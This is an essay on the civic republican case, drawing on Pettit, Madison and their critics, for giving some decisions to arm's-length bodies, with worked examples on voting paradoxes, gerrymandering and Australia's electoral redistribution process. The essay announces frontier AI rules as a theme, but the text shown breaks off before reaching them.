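# The Republican Case for Taking Some Decisions Away from Politicians, and What It Implies for Frontier AI Rules

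## Republican freedom and the problem of judging your own cause

Civic republicans define freedom as not living under anyone's unchecked power. "Republican" here refers to the Roman republic and the writers who looked back to it, not the US Republican Party. This tradition in political philosophy runs from Cicero through Machiavelli and the English opponents of absolute monarchy to the American founders. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived it in the late twentieth century.

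Pettit argues that a democracy serves its people better when appointed bodies, at some distance from elected politicians, make certain decisions, a conclusion many people find paradoxical. His argument starts from an unusual account of freedom and from the courtroom rule that no one should judge their own cause, which James Madison applied to politics. Many countries already set electoral boundaries and interest rates this way. Governments now face the same choice over frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, because someone has to decide which models a rule covers and who may stop a release.

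### A kind master is still a master

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin defined freedom as most people would, saying that you are free to the extent that other people do not interfere with your choices. Republicans answer with an old example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, of a slave whose good-natured master mostly leaves him alone. By Berlin's definition, the slave has a good deal of freedom. If he gets better at pleasing his master over the years, and the master interferes less as a result, the same definition implies that he is becoming freer, even though only his skill at pleasing has changed and his master can still whip him at any time.

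Republicans say that the slave was unfree all along, because of what the master *could* do. They call his condition domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, even if it never does. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, mentions a milder case, an employer whom the law allows to fire workers at will. Even if the boss is decent and has never fired anyone unfairly, a worker keeps her job only as long as he stays decent, and if she is sensible she thinks about that before she contradicts him in a meeting. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit accepts the comparison and adds that there must be no doorkeeper with the power to shut them.

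This argument is modeled on one of Berlin's own. Thomas Hobbes had held that an obstacle makes you unfree only if it blocks the thing you want to do. Berlin pointed out that on such a view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Republicans extend the objection, arguing that if only actual interference counts, a slave can free himself by flattering his master into leaving him alone.

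Some critics suspect that republican freedom is just a grander name for security. They care about how likely interference is, and a reliably kind master makes it unlikely. Republicans reply that a person with a reliably kind master still has a master. Readers will differ on whether that settles the matter. The dispute matters less for the design of institutions than one might think, because even someone who cares only about the likelihood of interference has reason to prefer a boss who must give reasons for decisions, since a kind boss may become less kind or retire.

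Pettit's definition also makes domination a matter of degree. Domination is worse the more easily and safely the powerful party can interfere, and improving that party's character does not reduce it. Rules help when they make interference harder or riskier, or let someone else check it. A boss who has to defend each dismissal before a tribunal has less power over his workers than one who does not, even if he is the nastier of the two.

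### Why the state raises the same worry

Somebody has to write and enforce such rules, and a state strong enough to protect workers from employers is also strong enough to dominate both. So republicans face the old question of who will keep the state in check.

Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Case for Depoliticising Government*, starts from the assumption that every citizen has an interest in a coercive central government that pursues only common avowable interests. These are interests that people on all sides can openly offer as reasons for a public decision. A minister may defend a new bridge by saying that it will shorten journeys, or that a poor district has waited long enough for one, but she cannot openly say that it will help her party hold the seat, even if that is why she chose it. If ministers can use the state's power for such hidden reasons, their power over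 citizens is arbitrary, even if they never use it that way.

In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit describes which reasons hold up in open debate. These include the general prosperity of the society, the assurance that no one enjoys special privileges, and a complaint from one group that the others accept as reasonable, such as that a measure will make life hard for people in the countryside. A bare appeal to one group's advantage does not hold up, nor does an appeal to an ideal that only some citizens share.

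A government that serves common interests simply because its ministers happen to be good people is like the kind master. White (2014), in *What Kind of Democracy Should We Want?*, therefore stresses that in Pettit's formula the state in a republic is *forced* to pursue the interests that citizens share. White also raises a difficulty. Citizens may agree that liberty and economic opportunity both matter and still weigh them differently, and there may be no single correct weighting. Asking for avowable reasons rules out some bad ones but seldom narrows the options to one policy. Pettit grants that people will usually disagree about weights, and he falls back on procedure. The reasons people share may still favour a way of deciding, such as a majority vote among representatives, referral to an impartial umpire, or even a lottery.

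How does anyone force a state to behave like this? Republican writers collected devices over some two thousand years, and Pettit lists them:

- the rule of law, so that officials cannot turn the state's power on an individual as such
- lawmaking by the vote of public bodies whose members must live under the laws they pass
- the dispersal of power among several bodies
- limits on how long anyone holds executive office
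- popular election
- channels through which citizens can learn what officials have decided and challenge it

The last of these is what Pettit calls contestation, a challenge to a public decision before a forum that can change it. Rome had early versions of several of the devices. Pettit (2024) recounts in *Dispersing Power within the State* that Roman citizens elected two consuls to share the top office and could appeal against an official's action to one of ten tribunes. All of the devices work better if officials must also give public reasons for their decisions, because a citizen can hardly contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. Elections are one of several safeguards on the list.

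### Judges and parties

The remaining idea, *nemo judex in sua causa* (Latin for "no one should be judge in his own cause"), comes from the courts. D. E. C. Yale (1974) wrote in *Iudex in Propria Causa* that it takes three people to make a case, a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge. If two of them are the same person, the outcome is not properly a judgment.

The rule against judging your own cause appears in the emperor Justinian's law code, and English lawyers usually cite Dr Bonham's Case of 1610. A college of physicians had the power to fine and imprison people who practised medicine without its licence, and Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that its officers were acting as judges and parties at once. The London Review of Books' *When Should a Judge Not Be a Judge?* recalls a plainer case, Tumey, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1927. It concerned a mayor who sat as a judge and whose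 town's funds grew with every fine he imposed. The objection to that arrangement holds even if the mayor is honest, much as the objection to mastery holds even if the master is kind.

In *The Federalist 10* (1787), written to persuade New Yorkers to accept the proposed US Constitution, James Madison extended the rule against judging your own cause from courts to legislatures. His subject was faction, by which he meant any group of citizens whose shared passion or interest sets them against the rights of others or the good of the whole. "No man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause," he wrote, because his interest would bias his judgment. He argued that a body of people is even less fit to be both judge and party, yet legislatures constantly act as both. When a legislature votes on a law about private debts, for example, its members include both creditors and debtors, so the more numerous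 side can expect to win. The problem is worse with taxes, since every shilling that a majority loads onto the minority is a shilling it keeps. Madison did not count on good character to fix this, because "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm."

Madison and Pettit use the same maxim but differ in two ways. For Madison, the parties judging their own cause are mostly classes of citizens, with legislators as their advocates. Pettit applies the maxim to politicians in general, who will respond to the wish to be re-elected even if they have the whole community's interests at heart. Pettit keeps Madison's diagnosis but proposes a different remedy. Madison wanted a large country governed by elected representatives, with so many factions that none could easily assemble an unjust majority. He did not propose to take tax or debt law away from the legislature.

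The maxim is also weaker than its fame suggests. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls it a misleading half-truth and lists many places where American public law ignores it. Federal judges rule on cases about judges' pay. Many legislatures set their own salaries, and many agencies write rules, prosecute people for breaking them and then judge the case. Sometimes no impartial decider exists, so moving the decision only changes whose bias counts. Sometimes an impartial decider exists but knows too little, or using one would do more harm than the bias does. Vermeule concludes that a conflict of interest never settles who should decide, and that we must also ask whether the conflict is avoidable and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. That seems right, and it makes the maxim a reason to compare the available deciders rather than a conclusive argument.

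### Interest and passion

Madison's definition of faction includes passion as well as interest, and he treated passion as a danger in its own right. He thought people would fall out over religion, over rival leaders, or, without a more serious cause, over the most frivolous distinctions. Axtmann's *Freedom and Political Form* (2019) quotes another Federalist paper, in which Madison warned that a people stirred by "some irregular passion" may demand measures it will later regret, and presented the Senate as a protection against such moments.

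Axtmann reads this as an elite's fear of ordinary people, and he has good evidence. John Milton, a hero of the English republicans, left the "rabble" out of his definition of the people, and the men who wrote the US Constitution were partly reacting against elected state legislatures that had passed relief for debtors and taxpayers. Pettit shifts much of the blame from the public to the politicians who try to sway it. But he keeps some of the older distrust, since he also holds that an electorate deciding policy for itself can be the most arbitrary ruler of all.

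Self-interest and passion corrupt a decision in different ways. A self-interested politician gains from the outcome. Pettit's example is a government tempted to spend money in marginal seats, which either party might win. In May 2001 Gary Humphries, the head of Canberra's local government, remarked that the city had done very well in the federal budget considering that it had no marginal seats. A newspaper printed the remark and nobody commented on it, because people took it for granted that governments spend money to win votes.

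When passion is the problem, the politician gains by exciting the public. Suppose that courts sentence most offenders to community service and the system works well. Sooner or later, one of those offenders will commit a horrific crime that a prison term would have prevented. A politician who protests loudly enough can count on newspapers and television to spread the outrage, and can pose as the only person who cares. That politician has no personal stake in what sentence anyone receives, but gains from the outcry whether or not tougher sentences do any good. Opposition politicians are especially well placed to benefit. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would cover the minister with the marginal seat but not this politician. The maxim about judging your own cause therefore applies closely to self-interest but only loosely to passion.

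Pettit traces both faults to the wish to win elections, but publicity affects them differently. A politician who relies on public anger for support needs publicity, whereas a minister who steers money towards a marginal seat usually has some reason to keep quiet about it, even if the Canberra remark suggests that exposure does not always hurt.

### Control at one remove

Pettit's remedy depends on a distinction between two ways of controlling a decision. Under what he calls "hands-on" control, politicians make the individual decisions. Under hands-off control, the legislature can set, change or abolish the terms on which someone else decides, but does not interfere in individual decisions. An appointed body that works on those terms, without day-to-day instruction, is called an arm's-length body.

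The Stanford Encyclopedia retells a story of Pettit's that illustrates the structure on a small scale. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them on less than twenty-four hours' notice, even if she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he holds the keys on her instructions, and she can have them back tomorrow.

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, operates at arm's length from Congress. Congress wrote the law that sets the bank's goals and can amend or repeal it, but does not vote on the interest rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this discretion leaves citizens no less free, provided the bank stays answerable to a shared public understanding of the goals it serves and the means it may use. A central bank that could choose its own goals would not meet this condition. The arrangement also constrains Congress,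 because members who dislike a particular rate decision must either accept it or change the law that governs every later decision as well.

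## Pettit's argument that democracy needs depoliticized decisions

Pettit set out the case for arm's-length bodies in 2001 and again, with much of the same text, in 2004. Both papers start from deliberative democracy, the ideal that citizens and officials should settle public questions by arguing about what is best for everyone instead of counting up private preferences. Pettit thinks this ideal calls for depoliticization, his word for moving a decision out of the direct control of elected politicians or voters. He adapts the old line about war and generals to say that democracy is too important to leave to the politicians. By contrast, people who like the deliberative ideal usually expect it to give ordinary voters more control over policy.

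### Three voters and a budget

Pettit's argument starts with a problem that can arise even when politicians are unselfish and voters are informed. He imagines a party with three voting members who decide, in the year before an election, what to do about taxes, defence and other spending. Member A wants to spend more on defence and pay for it by cutting other spending. B wants to cut defence and spend more on everything else. C wants to spend more on both and raise taxes to cover the cost. All three have coherent plans, have listened to each other, and are voting for what they take to be the public good. They decide each question separately by majority vote.

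| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No, cut it |
| B | No | No, cut it | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

The party has decided to spend more on everything without raising taxes, a plan that none of its members supports. Pettit (2024), in *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, gives a version of the example in which the government has promised neither to borrow nor to print money, so that borrowing can't serve as a way out.

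The puzzle came from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Larry Sager, who had noticed something similar in courts with several judges. In Pettit's illustration, a tenant sues her landlord after a boiler explodes. The landlord is liable only if he owed her a duty of care and she came to harm. One judge finds harm but no duty, another finds a duty but no harm, and the third finds both. So two of the three judges find harm and two find a duty, but two find the landlord not liable.

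In 2002 Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. It can arise under any procedure that bases the group's position on each question only on the members' views on that question, given a few other conditions that hardly anyone would dispute. It also gets worse over time. A cabinet may decide to hold taxes one year, spend more on defence the next and spend more on hospitals the year after, without anyone ever having voted for a contradiction. Some theorists hope that discussion will lead people to combinations of views that do not clash. Pettit prefers the advice of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wanted institutions that would survive even if every man were a knave.

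A small group can resolve such inconsistencies by keeping a record of its decisions and, when a new vote clashes with old ones, voting on which of them to revise. A party or a parliament can do this too, but millions of voters cannot, because they have no way to meet again and reconsider. Pettit concludes that voters should mostly choose people and only rarely decide policy. In 2001 he was arguing against a practical proposal. Some Australians wanted to let citizens force a referendum by collecting signatures, and new technology seemed likely to make monthly or even weekly votes affordable. On his account, representative government is already the first step in depoliticization.

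This is a good argument against governing by weekly referendum, though a referendum on three complete budgets could not produce a contradictory one. With A, B and C voting, it would produce a three-way tie. But the argument gives no reason to prefer an appointed commission to an elected parliament. Both can reconsider their decisions, and a commission that votes issue by issue and never reconsiders can produce the same contradictions.

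### What elections reward

Pettit argues against leaving certain decisions with representatives because they need to win the next election, which makes them judges in their own cause when they set electoral boundaries. He would also require a commission's approval for any proposed spending above a certain size that benefits a marginal seat. He does not say how to set up such a commission, only that anyone who takes deliberative democracy seriously should look into it.

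The wish for votes also does damage indirectly, because it gives power to whatever moves voters or presses hardest on politicians. Besides the outcry over light sentences, this includes what Pettit calls aspirational morality, which he illustrates with prostitution. Suppose a community has legalised brothels under strict rules and banned soliciting in the street. Most residents think prostitution is wrong, but the arrangement serves the community better than a ban would, because under a ban prostitutes would lose the law's protection against abuse and be less able to guard against disease. If a politician challenges voters to say whether they approve of prostitution, most will say they do not. Their answer gives their moral view, but the community has to choose between two legal arrangements, and someone who condemns prostitution could still prefer to regulate it.

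Unlike the politics of anger, taking the high moral ground doesn't depend on a lurid case, and Pettit grants that the ideals involved are reasonable. He thinks the same thing happens with addictive drugs, where it is good politics but not necessarily good government. His prostitution example is a little too convenient, though, because he stipulates that regulation works better, and whether it does is a large part of what people disagree about in real disputes.

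Lobbies are the remaining problem. If a new airport would help many people slightly and hurt a few badly, the few have more reason to organise and can do so more easily, a point the economist Mancur Olson made famous in the 1960s. Politicians who listen for the loudest response will hear mainly from the losers, and arguments over roads, prisons and airports turn into what Pettit describes as overblown rhetoric and mutual abuse.

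To counter lobbying, Pettit recommends the deliberative opinion poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin invented. The organisers choose about three hundred people at random, bring them together to hear information and discuss the issue, and then ask for their opinions. The participants are ordinary citizens who advise the government without deciding anything. So depoliticization covers both commissions and these polls, which have little in common except that they keep certain pressures away from a decision.

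### Appointees and their instructions

For issues that stir passion or moral feeling, Pettit wants something closer to an electoral commission. Parliament would appoint members who together represent the relevant expertise, the main currents of opinion and the public at large. They would issue guidelines, monitor the results and judge changes by their overall advantages and disadvantages. Parliament would keep control at arm's length. His other examples include auditors, statisticians, equality commissioners and census bureaus. He also notes that a commission spares politicians many fruitless battles.

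The legal scholar Mark Seidenfeld had reached a similar position in 1992, in *A Civic Republican Justification for the Bureaucratic State*, as Pettit acknowledges in his opening note. Seidenfeld argued that the US Congress yields too easily to political pressure and that the courts are too insulated from it. Administrative agencies fall somewhere in between, which makes them good candidates for the kind of public reasoning that republicans want.

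Giandomenico Majone, a theorist of European regulation, defends unelected bodies for a different reason. According to Spitz's *On the concept of a non-electoral democracy* (2023), he worried that elected governments cannot make lasting promises. Suppose a government brings in strict pollution rules with majority support. A year later there is a recession, an election is due, and voters care more about jobs. The government weakens the rules or quietly cuts the inspectors' funding, polluters learn that they can ignore the law, and part of what the country has already spent is wasted. Majone would give such decisions to a body that does not face elections.

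Nobody in that story needs to have a bad motive. The voters' priorities changed and the government followed them, which many people would call democracy working. Majone's argument therefore applies much more widely than Pettit's, since almost any long-term policy suffers when governments change their minds. He limits it by leaving all decisions that redistribute resources to elected politicians and only the "technical" ones to experts. Spitz argues that the case for unelected bodies rests on tacit assumptions that are hard to maintain once stated. The distinction between technical and redistributive decisions seems questionable, because a pollution rule that closes a factory also moves a good deal of money from some people to others. Pettit's argument is easier to defend because it covers only decisions that electoral incentives distort.

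### A will or a set of reasons

Giving decisions to unelected people still sounds undemocratic. Abraham Lincoln wanted government of the people, by the people and for the people, but Spitz remarks that some theorists now seem to think a government can be *for* the people only if it is not *by* them.

Pettit replies that whether his proposals are undemocratic depends on what democracy is for. On the more familiar view, democracy lets a people assert its collective will, much as a free individual runs their own life. Referendums express that will most directly, followed by elections in which voters choose representatives for their programmes. Pettit concedes that his proposals are undemocratic on this view, because every power given to an appointee is taken from the people's representatives.

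Pettit prefers to think of democracy as a way of making government act only on public valuation, his term for the reasons that all sides accept in open debate. An appointed commission can therefore be as democratic as a parliament if it follows those reasons more reliably.

Pettit admits that he offers no real defence of this second view, but he makes two remarks in its favour. The first is that a collective will requires a collective agent, and a population of millions is too loosely organised to be one, as the example of the three voters and their budget shows. The second is that he, like republicans before him, finds the idea of a country governed by common reasons attractive. The remark about agency gives this view too little support, because someone can believe that every adult should have an equal say over the laws without believing that the nation is a collective agent.

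### Authors and editors

If government should act on the reasons people share, it can go wrong in two ways. It can overlook a policy those reasons support, which Pettit calls a false negative, or adopt one they do not support, which he calls a false positive.

Elections guard against governments overlooking policies that the public would welcome. Parties that want votes have every reason to look for such policies, and to carry them out once in office for fear of losing the next election. Pettit says that campaign money and lobbying distort this competition, but he thinks it basically works.

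Elections do much less to stop a policy that serves only a faction. A majority may vote for its own advantage at the expense of everyone else, or insiders with money and connections may slip their interests into policy where nobody is looking. Here Pettit relies on contestation, and he insists that a challenge must have some prospect of success. He compares elected representatives to authors, who write the laws in the people's name, and individual citizens to editors. A newspaper's editors control what it prints in three ways:

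- **Virtual control.** They could have stopped an article that they let through untouched, so they share responsibility for it.
- **Inhibitory control.** Writers guess what the editors will object to and leave it out.
- **Interventional control.** The editors reject a piece, change it or negotiate with its author.

Citizens with good channels of complaint have three kinds of control over decisions. If nobody appeals against a decision to close a village school, the closure stands partly for that reason. If officials drop the plan because they expect parents to fight it, the parents have controlled the decision without acting. Parents have to go before a tribunal only in the third case, when they appeal against the closure.

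Editors save themselves work by sending authors guidelines in advance, and Pettit argues that a society can likewise reduce the need for contestation. It can put some things beyond a government's reach in a constitution, require officials to consult before they decide, or give the decisions that most tempt politicians to arm's-length appointees. Contestation itself also requires depoliticization, because a citizen's complaint must be heard by a court or ombudsman rather than by the politicians who caused it.

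Comparing citizens to newspaper editors makes them sound more powerful than they are. An editor can throw out an article, but a citizen can only ask a judge or tribunal to throw out a decision, which takes time and often money. Axtmann points to research on political participation showing that people who are neither affluent nor well educated take part less and have fewer organisations acting for them. In practice, some citizens challenge decisions often while others never do.

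### Can an official nobody elected represent anyone?

By 2010 Pettit claimed that the members of a central bank or a statistics bureau represent the public in their own right, which he had not claimed in 2004. Some representatives act for you by responding to your wishes, as elected politicians are supposed to. Others, whom he calls indicative, make decisions that are evidence of what you would decide in their place. A random sample of citizens is the clearest example. If three hundred people chosen by lot study a question and reach a conclusion, you have some reason to think you would have reached it too.

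Axtmann quotes Pettit extending the idea to ombudsmen, statisticians, auditors, central bankers, electoral commissioners and judges. Equality by Lot's *Representation and Randomness, Part One* (2010), a post on a blog about choosing public officials by lottery, calls this extension unjustified on Pettit's own argument because such people do not resemble the public. A central banker's education, income and friends are unlike those of the average citizen. Axtmann adds that the idea reverses representation, since the official no longer follows the citizen's preferences and the citizen is instead presumed reasonable enough to adopt the official's reasoning.

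Pettit answers that we can appoint these officials "under such tight constraints and with such precise briefs" that their decisions do stand in for ours. That is plausible for officials who apply a clear rule, but it becomes less plausible as their discretion grows. Any competent statistician who counted the unemployed by a published method would get roughly the same number, so the statistician's personal ties hardly matter. The claim is much less plausible for a commission that weighs the costs and benefits of legal brothels, because two sensible commissioners could follow their instructions to the letter and still disagree.

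### Four conditions

Pettit's model throughout is the electoral commission, and his few sentences about it explain why the arrangement seems acceptable even to people who dislike unelected power. Representatives have an obvious interest in where the lines fall. The commission works to strict guidelines that all sides of politics have had to accept. If it cannot justify a decision, it faces an outcry from the public and from politicians. And parliament keeps ultimate control. Those remarks yield four conditions that make a decision fit for an arm's-length body:

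1. Politicians have a stake in the outcome or an incentive to stir up anger about it.
2. People on different sides have agreed a standard in advance.
3. Others can check the decision, and those it affects can contest it.
4. The legislature keeps hands-off control.

Pettit never presents these conditions as a list or a test, and they depart from his account of electoral commissions in two ways. The incentive to stir up anger comes from his discussion of sentencing. The condition about checking requires more than an outcry, because an outcry changes nothing unless some forum can act on it, and his account of contestation includes the need for such a forum.

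Some of his proposals do badly by this standard. Politicians clearly have a stake in spending on marginal seats, but no agreed formula says which town should get the next bridge, so a commission with a veto would have to make up its own. His forum on prostitution and drugs would start work while people still disagreed about what the law is for.

### The case for equal votes

The sharpest criticism of this approach comes from the political theorist Nadia Urbinati. Her targets in *Unpolitical Democracy* (Urbinati 2010) include philosophers who consider themselves friends of democracy, and she calls their approach "criticism from within". They dislike what partisan politics does to independent thinking and impartial judgment, so they look for places where democracy can operate without it. Urbinati objects on three grounds.

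She argues that they use deliberation strategically, as an antidote to democratic procedures such as voting and majority rule. Pettit's argument illustrates this. If democracy means government by shared reasons, then a vote that goes against those reasons has failed as democracy, and someone who did not win the vote can declare it a failure.

She also objects that the unpolitical ideal leaves democracy with a purely negative purpose. Her objection fits a remark by Pettit, quoted by Axtmann, that democracy's entire reason for being is to guard against domination by the state. On that view, people vote to protect themselves from government, and it is hard to explain why they might value governing together.

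Her remaining objection is that the approach reduces political judgment to a model "tailored around justice", that of a court. A judge has no stake in the case, and decides what happened and what an existing rule requires. Citizens and legislators have to decide what the rules should be, and they all have a stake because they will live under the result. It is normal for people to vote for a party because it will look after people like them, but a judge who decided cases that way would deserve to be dismissed.

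Urbinati (2012), in *Competing for Liberty*, traces the problem to the republican tradition. Its idea of liberty took shape in opposition to democracy as well as monarchy, and she thinks modern admirers overlook the opposition to democracy. Urbinati (2014), in *Democracy Disfigured*, treats the unpolitical, the populist and the plebiscitary as three ways of disfiguring democracy. She and Pettit both distrust rule by plebiscite, but they disagree about whether the remedy lies in parties and parliaments or outside them.

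The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron and the political theorist Richard Bellamy give the positive argument for voting. They developed it against courts that strike down laws, but much of it applies to any unelected body. They start from the liberal philosopher John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people disagree about religion and morality because evidence is hard to weigh, concepts are vague and everyone has led a different life. Rawls thought that they could still agree on the basic principles of justice. Waldron and Bellamy answer that evidence is just as hard to weigh in an argument about privacy or free speech, and that people even disagree about which procedures are fair. They conclude that nobody can claim to know other people's interests better than those people do. Decisions still have to be made, and the fair way to make them is to give everyone an equal say through elections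 and majority rule.

Bellamy adds that independence from politics does not make anyone neutral. A body that never faces voters tends to absorb the assumptions of successful people in the profession it recruits from, and elections cannot correct those assumptions.

He objects that editors must distinguish a group that nobody listened to from one that had a fair hearing and lost. Suppose a legislature decides where to build an airport after weighing noise, the environment and jobs, and the neighbours go to court claiming that the process slighted them. To rule on that, the judges must decide how much the neighbours' interests should have counted against everyone else's, which is the question the legislature has just answered. The losers then get a second hearing, and the people with the best lawyers will get the most second hearings. Editors can also strike down laws they should have left alone.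 In the early twentieth century, American courts threw out about 150 labour laws, including bans on child labour, in the name of freedom of contract.

### What Pettit can answer

Some of this criticism does not apply to Pettit. Bellamy accepts that courts can raise the alarm for people whom the legislature has overlooked, provided that the legislature has the final word. An arm's-length body under hands-off control meets that requirement. A parliament that dislikes what its electoral commission does can rewrite the commission's instructions by ordinary law, whereas a legislature that loses in a constitutional court usually has to amend the constitution. In a handout for a lecture to the Royal Society of New South Wales, Pettit (2024) adds that citizens can control a government made up of many separate bodies by changing its constitution or by influencing how it behaves. Their influence may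 be on standby, available but unused. Standby control matters only if people would use it, and a legislature that never revisits a commission's mandate has in effect given up that control.

Urbinati's point about courts is also weaker where an agreed standard exists. Checking whether districts have equal populations is the kind of work judges do, and treating it that way takes nothing away from political judgment. Her objection still applies fully to a body that has to choose the standard itself.

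Pettit answers Waldron and Bellamy's point about disagreement by arguing that people who cannot agree on how much a consideration weighs can still agree that it is relevant. He asks us to picture people on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble and decide to form a human chain. They may disagree about whether height or strength matters more in choosing who goes in front, but they agree that both are relevant. Nobody can say "put me in front, because I want to be in the photographs" and expect the others to treat that as a reason.

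Over the years, even a society as divided as the United States builds up a stock of such considerations. Pettit's examples include the principles that separate is not equal, that victims of natural disasters should get public help, that the government should collect statistics impartially, and that officials should declare and avoid conflicts of interest. The last two come close to an argument for arm's-length bodies, and people on both sides of politics profess them. Those who do not believe them still have to pretend they do, which limits what they can openly propose.

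Pettit also explains where the stock should come from. People who must reach a decision are tempted to bargain, as the tall man in the beach example may do by refusing to join the chain unless he gets his place in front. People who don't have to decide are mostly free of that temptation. Pettit therefore wants ordinary citizens to discuss policy in workplaces, churches, unions and citizens' assemblies without having to settle it, and to offer only reasons that people on other sides could accept as relevant. Officials then make decisions on the terms those discussions have established. In theory, this answers the charge that experts choose the norms. But Axtmann complains that Pettit never explains what a "neutral" consideration would look like in any actual area of policy, and the beach example doesn't include one either.

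Pettit thinks the system works if it passes a "tough-luck test", meaning that people who lose have good reason to think their defeat was bad luck and not the work of a hostile will or powerful elite. Axtmann finds this too comfortable, since the same groups tend to lose repeatedly, and differences in power explain that better than luck does. Pettit could accept this and reply that the system those groups face fails his test.

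Two objections still stand. One concerns how much weight each shared reason should get. White doubts that shared reasons narrow the options much, and this doubt also applies to Pettit's later account. Pettit himself says that shared standards need not bring consensus. In the airport case, everyone may agree that noise and jobs matter and still want different airports. Pettit would say that shared reasons can at least recommend a procedure. But Waldron and Bellamy deny that people agree about procedures, and if any procedure has a claim to settle how much noise a job is worth, it is surely the vote of an elected assembly. So the legislature should do the weighing before an arm's-length body starts work. If that body is told only to serve the public interest, it will do the weighing itself.

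The other objection concerns who decides what counts as passion. Pettit thinks a good commission would keep the politics of passion and moralism out of its decisions. Yet the American civil rights movement was passionate, and its leaders often argued in religious terms that many of their opponents did not share. The movement set out to change which reasons the country accepted, and it won the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 from an elected Congress. Pettit himself lists the principle that separate is not equal among shared American standards, and it became one largely because of that movement. A commission appointed in 1950 to keep moralism out of public decisions might well have excluded the movement's arguments.

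Pettit partly allows for this, since he says that reformers may invent new terms of argument as long as all sides come to accept them. He does not say who should decide while one side still refuses. Before taking a decision away from an angry public, it would be safer to show that the anger defeats the public's own aims. If people want less crime, but longer sentences are expensive and don't reduce it, both sides can check the crime figures. The complaint that voters are being emotional gives them no similar evidence to check.

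## Electoral boundaries

Pettit modelled his arm's-length bodies on the electoral commission, and drawing boundaries is also the decision in which politicians' stake is easiest to measure. Where each district elects one member, the same votes can produce very different parliaments depending on where the boundaries lie.

### Fifty voters, five districts

Suppose a state has 50 voters, of whom 30 support the Orange party and 20 support the Purple party. They elect five representatives from districts of ten voters each. The table shows the votes in each district under three maps, with the Orange votes first.

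| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 | District 5 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | Orange 5, Purple 0 |
| Map 2 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 9–1 | 9–1 | Orange 2, Purple 3 |
| Map 3 | 10–0 | 10–0 | 10–0 | 0–10 | 0–10 | Orange 3, Purple 2 |

Map 1 spreads Orange's voters evenly, so Purple wins no seats with 40 per cent of the vote. Map 2 packs 18 Orange voters into two districts, which Orange wins by far more than it needs, and leaves only 12 for the other three. Purple wins those three by 6 to 4 and controls the state with the same 40 per cent. Americans call this kind of line-drawing gerrymandering. Map 3 gives each party seats in exact proportion to its votes, but no district has a close election.

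A party that controls the legislature and draws the map chooses, within limits, how many seats it will hold after the next election. Individual members also have a stake, because adding or removing a few streets can make a seat safe.

In 2016 Republicans won 53.3 per cent of North Carolina's vote for the US House of Representatives and 10 of the state's 13 seats. Aybas, Celebi and Dutt (2026), in *Representation in District-Based Elections*, quote David Lewis, the Republican legislator who co-chaired the redistricting: "I think electing Republicans is better than electing Democrats." Lewis added that he had drawn the map to foster what he thought was better for the country. Even if he was sincere, the map still put the state's Democrats at a disadvantage.

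Lewis also openly admitted a partisan motive, which a minister in Pettit's theory would have to hide. American law partly explains his candour. A court had just struck down the state's previous map as a racial gerrymander, and a partisan motive was safer to admit than a racial one. It became safer still in 2019, when the Supreme Court ruled on Lewis's map and held that federal courts cannot hear complaints about partisan gerrymandering, because the Constitution gives judges no workable standard for deciding when partisan advantage is excessive. Publicity cannot shame politicians out of a partisan motive when admitting it helps them in court, as it now does when a legislature is accused of sorting voters by race.

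### How Australia draws its lines

Pettit published his 2001 paper in an Australian law journal, and the way Australia draws its federal electoral boundaries closely fits his description. Australians call redrawing the map a redistribution. The process has six steps, and the Australian Electoral Commission describes it as independent of both government and parliament.

1. The commission must start a redistribution when a state gains or loses seats, when more than a third of its districts have been over 10 per cent away from the average size for more than two months, or when seven years have passed since the last one. The seven-year rule set off the review announced in the Australian Electoral Commission's *Redistribution of Federal Electoral Divisions in South Australia* (2025).
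2. Four officials form a committee. They are the national Electoral Commissioner, the commission's senior officer in the state, the state's surveyor-general and its auditor-general.
3. The committee invites suggestions from anyone who cares to make them, publishes them and invites comments.
4. The committee proposes a map and publishes it.
5. Anyone may object. Two more people join the four to consider the objections: the commission's chair, who is a serving or retired judge, and its remaining member, who according to the Australian Electoral Commission (2024) is currently the head of the national statistics office. This larger group may hold an inquiry.
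6. The six decide. If their map differs significantly from the committee's, they first invite further objections. They publish their reasons, and parliament does not vote on the result.

In the fourth step, the committee must keep each district's current enrolment within 10 per cent of the state average, and its projected enrolment about three and a half years later within 3.5 per cent of the projected average. If the projected average is 120,000 voters, every district's projected enrolment must be between 115,800 and 124,200. Within those limits the committee considers communities of interest, transport and communications, physical features and, last, the existing boundaries. The law does not list how people vote as a factor.

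Most of the six are members because of another job they hold. A government that wanted a friendlier map would have to find a compliant auditor-general and surveyor-general well in advance, and would still face the numerical limits and the published objections. The ACE Project, an international reference service on running elections, reports that Australia's main parties agree the membership is appropriate and politically neutral.

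The fifth step, where citizens contest the decision, is the weak one because four of the six people who consider their objections drew the map. This breaks the rule against judging your own cause. The breach is less serious than it would be in a legislature, because an auditor-general gains nothing from where a boundary runs. But people defend their own work out of pride, so a separate panel would probably be better. Otherwise Australia's process meets the four conditions for an arm's-length decision about as well as any real institution could. Parliament can still change the tolerances or the membership by ordinary law.

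### Britain and California

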